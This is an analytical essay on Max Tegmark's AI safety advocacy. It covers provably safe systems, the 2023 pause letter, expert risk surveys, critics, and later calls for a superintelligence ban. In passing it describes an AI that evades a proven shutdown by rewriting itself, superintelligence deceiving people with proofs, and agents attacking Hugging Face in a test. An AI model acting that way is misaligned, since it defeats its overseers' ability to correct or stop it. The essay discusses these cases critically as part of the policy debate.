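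Yudkowsky's objection is that a superintelligent AI could lie to people with such a proof. Tegmark replied that code would check the proof, and code can't be persuaded. Even a superintelligence, he said, couldn't prove that there are only finitely many primes. Euclid showed more than 2,000 years ago that there are infinitely many, so any proof to the contrary must contain a mistake, and a checker will reject it however intelligent the AI is.

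This is a good answer if the checker has no bugs and the computer runs it correctly. But a valid proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and people could write the wrong specification. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody yet knows how to state formally what they want once the real world is involved. It gives the example of an AI that comes with a valid proof that it will switch itself off within a day. When run, the program rewrites itself into a different one and keeps going, because the mathematical description left out something the real machine could do.

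In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) try to deal with this by requiring proofs at many points. They imagine terrorists who use AGI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and then spread it with drones. Under their scheme, the AI would refuse to produce the design without a proof that it was safe for humans. The chips in data centres would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would also need proofs before they would work.

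Some of these checks look much more practical than others. Engineers can say exactly what it means for a chip to run only programs with a valid certificate. To prove that a virus is harmless, someone would first have to describe human biology mathematically, which nobody can do. The scheme could therefore restrict who uses dangerous equipment long before it could show that a superintelligent AI was safe.

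Recent results support the part of the plan that relies on AI to find proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported tests of what he calls vericoding, in which AI writes a program along with a proof that it is correct. AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of verifying code, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Mathematicians are seeing similar progress. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer could check.

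Companies have begun to use related methods on AI agents too. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* describes an Amazon product that translates a written policy, such as a staff handbook, into formal rules. Users try the rules on test cases and correct them when the translation is wrong. This works for a handbook because mistakes do little harm and the company can keep revising the rules. Tegmark wants to apply proofs to machines more intelligent than people, where he thinks there might be no chance to correct the first mistake. He hopes that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into code that people can verify. He calls this a conjecture, and success at writing small verified programs doesn't yet show that it is true.

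## The pause letter, the "Don't Look Up" essay and the responses

Tegmark's campaign for a pause in AI development was two weeks old when Fridman released the third interview. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Tegmark signed, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly.

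During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". People could keep using GPT-4, and most AI research would continue. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They quoted a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had arrived.

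Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually reached 31,810. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said its staff had written the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The letter leaked before FLI was ready to verify signatures, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. FLI also acknowledged that some real signatories disagreed with parts of the letter, so the total is a better measure of how many people were alarmed than of how many wanted exactly this pause.

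### Six months and China

The loudest objection Tegmark heard was "But China!", and he chose a short pause partly to answer it. He ridiculed the idea that six months could decide a geopolitical race, and FLI agreed that other countries couldn't catch up in that time. He also told Fridman that China's government feared losing control too, and noted that it had jailed a scientist for a reckless experiment on human genetics.

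He was probably right about the six months in 2023, since Chinese companies took roughly a year to release models comparable to GPT-4. The argument is much weaker now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best American models on sale. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Chinese companies could match the best American models on sale and perhaps surpass them.

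That may overstate how far they would get. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and following is easier than leading, especially for companies that train on their rivals' outputs. But the length of the pause is now not enough on its own to dismiss the objection.

FLI conceded that the coordination it wanted "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a pause short enough to protect the American lead was too short to finish the work. Extending it would have revived the objection about China. Tegmark's other reply, that losing control to an AI would be worse than losing a race to China, applies to a pause of any length, but it depends on persuading both countries that they would lose control.

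### The asteroid essay

Tegmark's essay in TIME, published on 25 April 2023, opens by comparing AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. People would presumably rush to deflect such an asteroid. Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers saw the same chance of extinction from AI, yet most people responded with denial, mockery or resignation. He likened their response to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and journalists dismiss the scientists who discover that a comet is about to hit Earth.

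He then answered excuses for ignoring the asteroid. Some people thought it was a long way off, so he cited the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had cut his forecast for general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less. Others expected AI to stop at human level. He repeated his point that machines could design better machines, this time quoting the mathematician I. J. Good. Tegmark thought each round of redesign might take weeks or hours once no humans were involved, and that only the laws of physics would end the process.

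He had heard the objection that large language models probably couldn't improve themselves that quickly, and he replied that Good's argument doesn't require the next machine to have the same design. Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics with far less training data and about 12 watts of power, so better designs must exist. That doesn't show how quickly a machine would find them, because some experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

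Tegmark also rejected the view that AI is the natural next stage of cosmic life. In *Life 3.0* he had left readers to decide whether humanity might happily hand the world to artificial descendants. He now thought that a superintelligence people stumbled into would probably lack anything like human compassion or consciousness, and would be more like "an unstoppable plague" than a worthy heir. He had already raised the fear about consciousness in 2018, when he was asking people to choose a future and not yet warning them against this one.

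The asteroid analogy shows why a 10% chance of extinction would be an emergency, but it describes the evidence less well. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from observations and well-tested laws, while AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the chance of extinction. Unlike an asteroid, AI could also bring benefits such as cures for diseases, which is why so many people want to keep building it. On the other hand, people can decide not to build AI, a choice they don't have with an asteroid.

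It isn't clear whether Tegmark made the "Don't Look Up" comparison in his 2023 interview with Fridman. An automated summary of the episode includes his complaint that there was little serious public debate about AGI, but doesn't mention the film. He did keep using the comparison after the essay. In September 2023 he told TIME that the film was an excellent picture of where people were and where they were heading. On Lever Time, he praised the film's co-writer, David Sirota, for a scene in which the president's chief of staff shrugs off the warning because people predict the end of the world every day.

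### Where the 10% came from

Tegmark took his figure from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Respondents got different questions, and only 162 answered the one about how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median answer was 10%.

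Another 149 people estimated the chance of the same outcome from future AI advances in general. Their median was 5%, which is odd because the general question includes every case covered by the narrower one, so its answer should be at least as high. The two groups were small and the wording may have swayed them, but either way the estimates are too rough to support fine distinctions. Answers to a third question, about the long-run effects of human-level AI, support Tegmark's position more. Of the respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, although a quarter gave it no chance at all.

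Tegmark's "half" was a fair reading of some of the answers, but he left out disempowerment and the lower median. He also wrote about "AI researchers" although most of those contacted hadn't replied.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey that autumn, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It drew answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which puts Tegmark's "half" near the top of the range. The larger sample removes the worry about tiny groups, but the people who replied may still differ from those who didn't. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

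None of this matters much to the asteroid argument, because people would also want to deflect an asteroid with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The bigger problem is that researchers who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting what it will do, and the surveys can't show whether they are.

### The critics

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that learning to align a superintelligence could take decades and people wouldn't get a second try. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres. Tegmark told Fridman that he shared Yudkowsky's fear that humans might well not survive, but didn't think the situation was hopeless. He thought people who convince themselves they can't succeed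 stop trying. This responds to Yudkowsky's pessimism but not to his argument that a six-month pause was too little. Tegmark's later demands moved closer to Yudkowsky's.

The sharpest criticism from the other direction came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. FLI's letter had cited their well-known paper on language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as a source on the risks of AI. The four replied that talk of powerful "digital minds" distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, but they supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks.

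FLI answered that people could work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and rules on misleading claims about AI. Tegmark compared the criticism to refusing to discuss an asteroid because it would distract from climate change. He is right that one danger doesn't make another less real, but lawmakers have limited time, so the critics' worry about attention is also reasonable. The best evidence against that worry is the AI Act, which regulates both everyday uses of AI and serious risks from the most capable models.

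Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, thought the pause was a mistake. In a joint broadcast that April, they argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. LeCun also thought it was too early to make human-level AI safe because nobody knew how to design it, just as nobody could design seat belts before there were cars. Tegmark answered that people would lose the wisdom race if they waited for an accident to learn from. He also quoted Ng's 2016 quip that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as an example of confidence that had turned out to be misplaced.

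Both sides can find support in later events. The models companies trained in the six months after the letter didn't escape anyone's control, so a pause would have delayed useful technology without preventing a disaster in that period. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in 2026, which weakens the case for regulating only finished products.

Altman made a more practical complaint at an MIT event in April 2023, saying the letter was missing "most technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. FLI suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the total amount of computation in a training run, which regulators can measure. This rule is workable but gets less accurate as companies find other ways to improve their models. OpenAI's o1, for example, owed much of its strength to the extra computation it used when answering.

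### What the companies and governments did

No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within four months of signing the letter. OpenAI came closest to complying, though apparently by coincidence. Altman told the US Senate that May that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. This wasn't the pause Tegmark had asked for, because outsiders couldn't verify it and OpenAI's rivals carried on.

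Governments did more. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and share safety test results, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models.

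It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter. FLI noted that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press governments to adopt ethical rules for AI. But ChatGPT had made AI a political issue months earlier, and some of these measures would surely have come anyway. The letter did not achieve its main demand, but it probably helped make the subject respectable.

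### From a pause to a ban

Tegmark didn't return to his earlier position after the six months ended. In October 2023, FLI and the youth group Encode Justice asked the United States to license advanced AI. Two years later, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed the call, over four times as many as signed the pause letter.

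The ban on superintelligence would demand more than the pause letter had, because it would have no fixed end and would need the force of law. But it would cover fewer systems, since companies could still build models far more powerful than GPT-4, the limit set in the letter. A six-month pause could plausibly go ahead without China, but an open-ended ban couldn't, so Tegmark needed the treaty he had predicted in 2024.

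He defended the ban in a debate with Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, published in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. They discussed how to define superintelligence, whether to require safety standards before harm occurs, and how a ban would affect competition with China. The definition is a serious difficulty because a company can measure the computation in a training run before it starts, but may not know whether a model will be superintelligent until the model is built. A regulator would therefore have to forbid less capable models to be sure of preventing superintelligence.

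Through 2026 Tegmark kept pressing for laws rather than promises. When the US Department of War gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its models in February, he said that people's safety and rights shouldn't depend on "a company's internal policy". In late October, Zazoom Social News' *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported his warning that the technology was out of control and that Musk and Altman were trapped in the same race. Two weeks later he appeared on his own institute's podcast, in the episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*.

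By then several heads of AI companies partly agreed with Tegmark. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, days after a researcher left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Musk and Altman backed the call. Their support still fell short of Tegmark's demands. Amodei opposed a general pause, and the legislation he outlined in November included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

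Karpf (2026) distrusted the offer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He didn't think the industry should police itself.

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Tegmark signed a harsher attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of making a "reckless attempt to amass power". The signatory list names Tegmark as FLI's founder and chair and Anthony Aguirre as its president. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the signatories also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

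The statement is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's account of Moloch. When announcing it, the Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitments to unilateral pauses, but in 2023 Tegmark had written that "No player can pause alone" and said that the leaders of AGI companies had the best intentions. The other charges fit his views better, because competition doesn't force a company to advertise itself as safe or to lobby for weaker laws. Tegmark also signed the statement rather than writing it, so it is weaker evidence of his views than his own essays.

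The dispute had reached Congress by December. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported safety experts' objection that Amodei's plan would still allow dangerous progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promoting a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards were in place. The bill came close to combining what Tegmark had asked for in 2023 and 2025, but Congress hadn't passed it.
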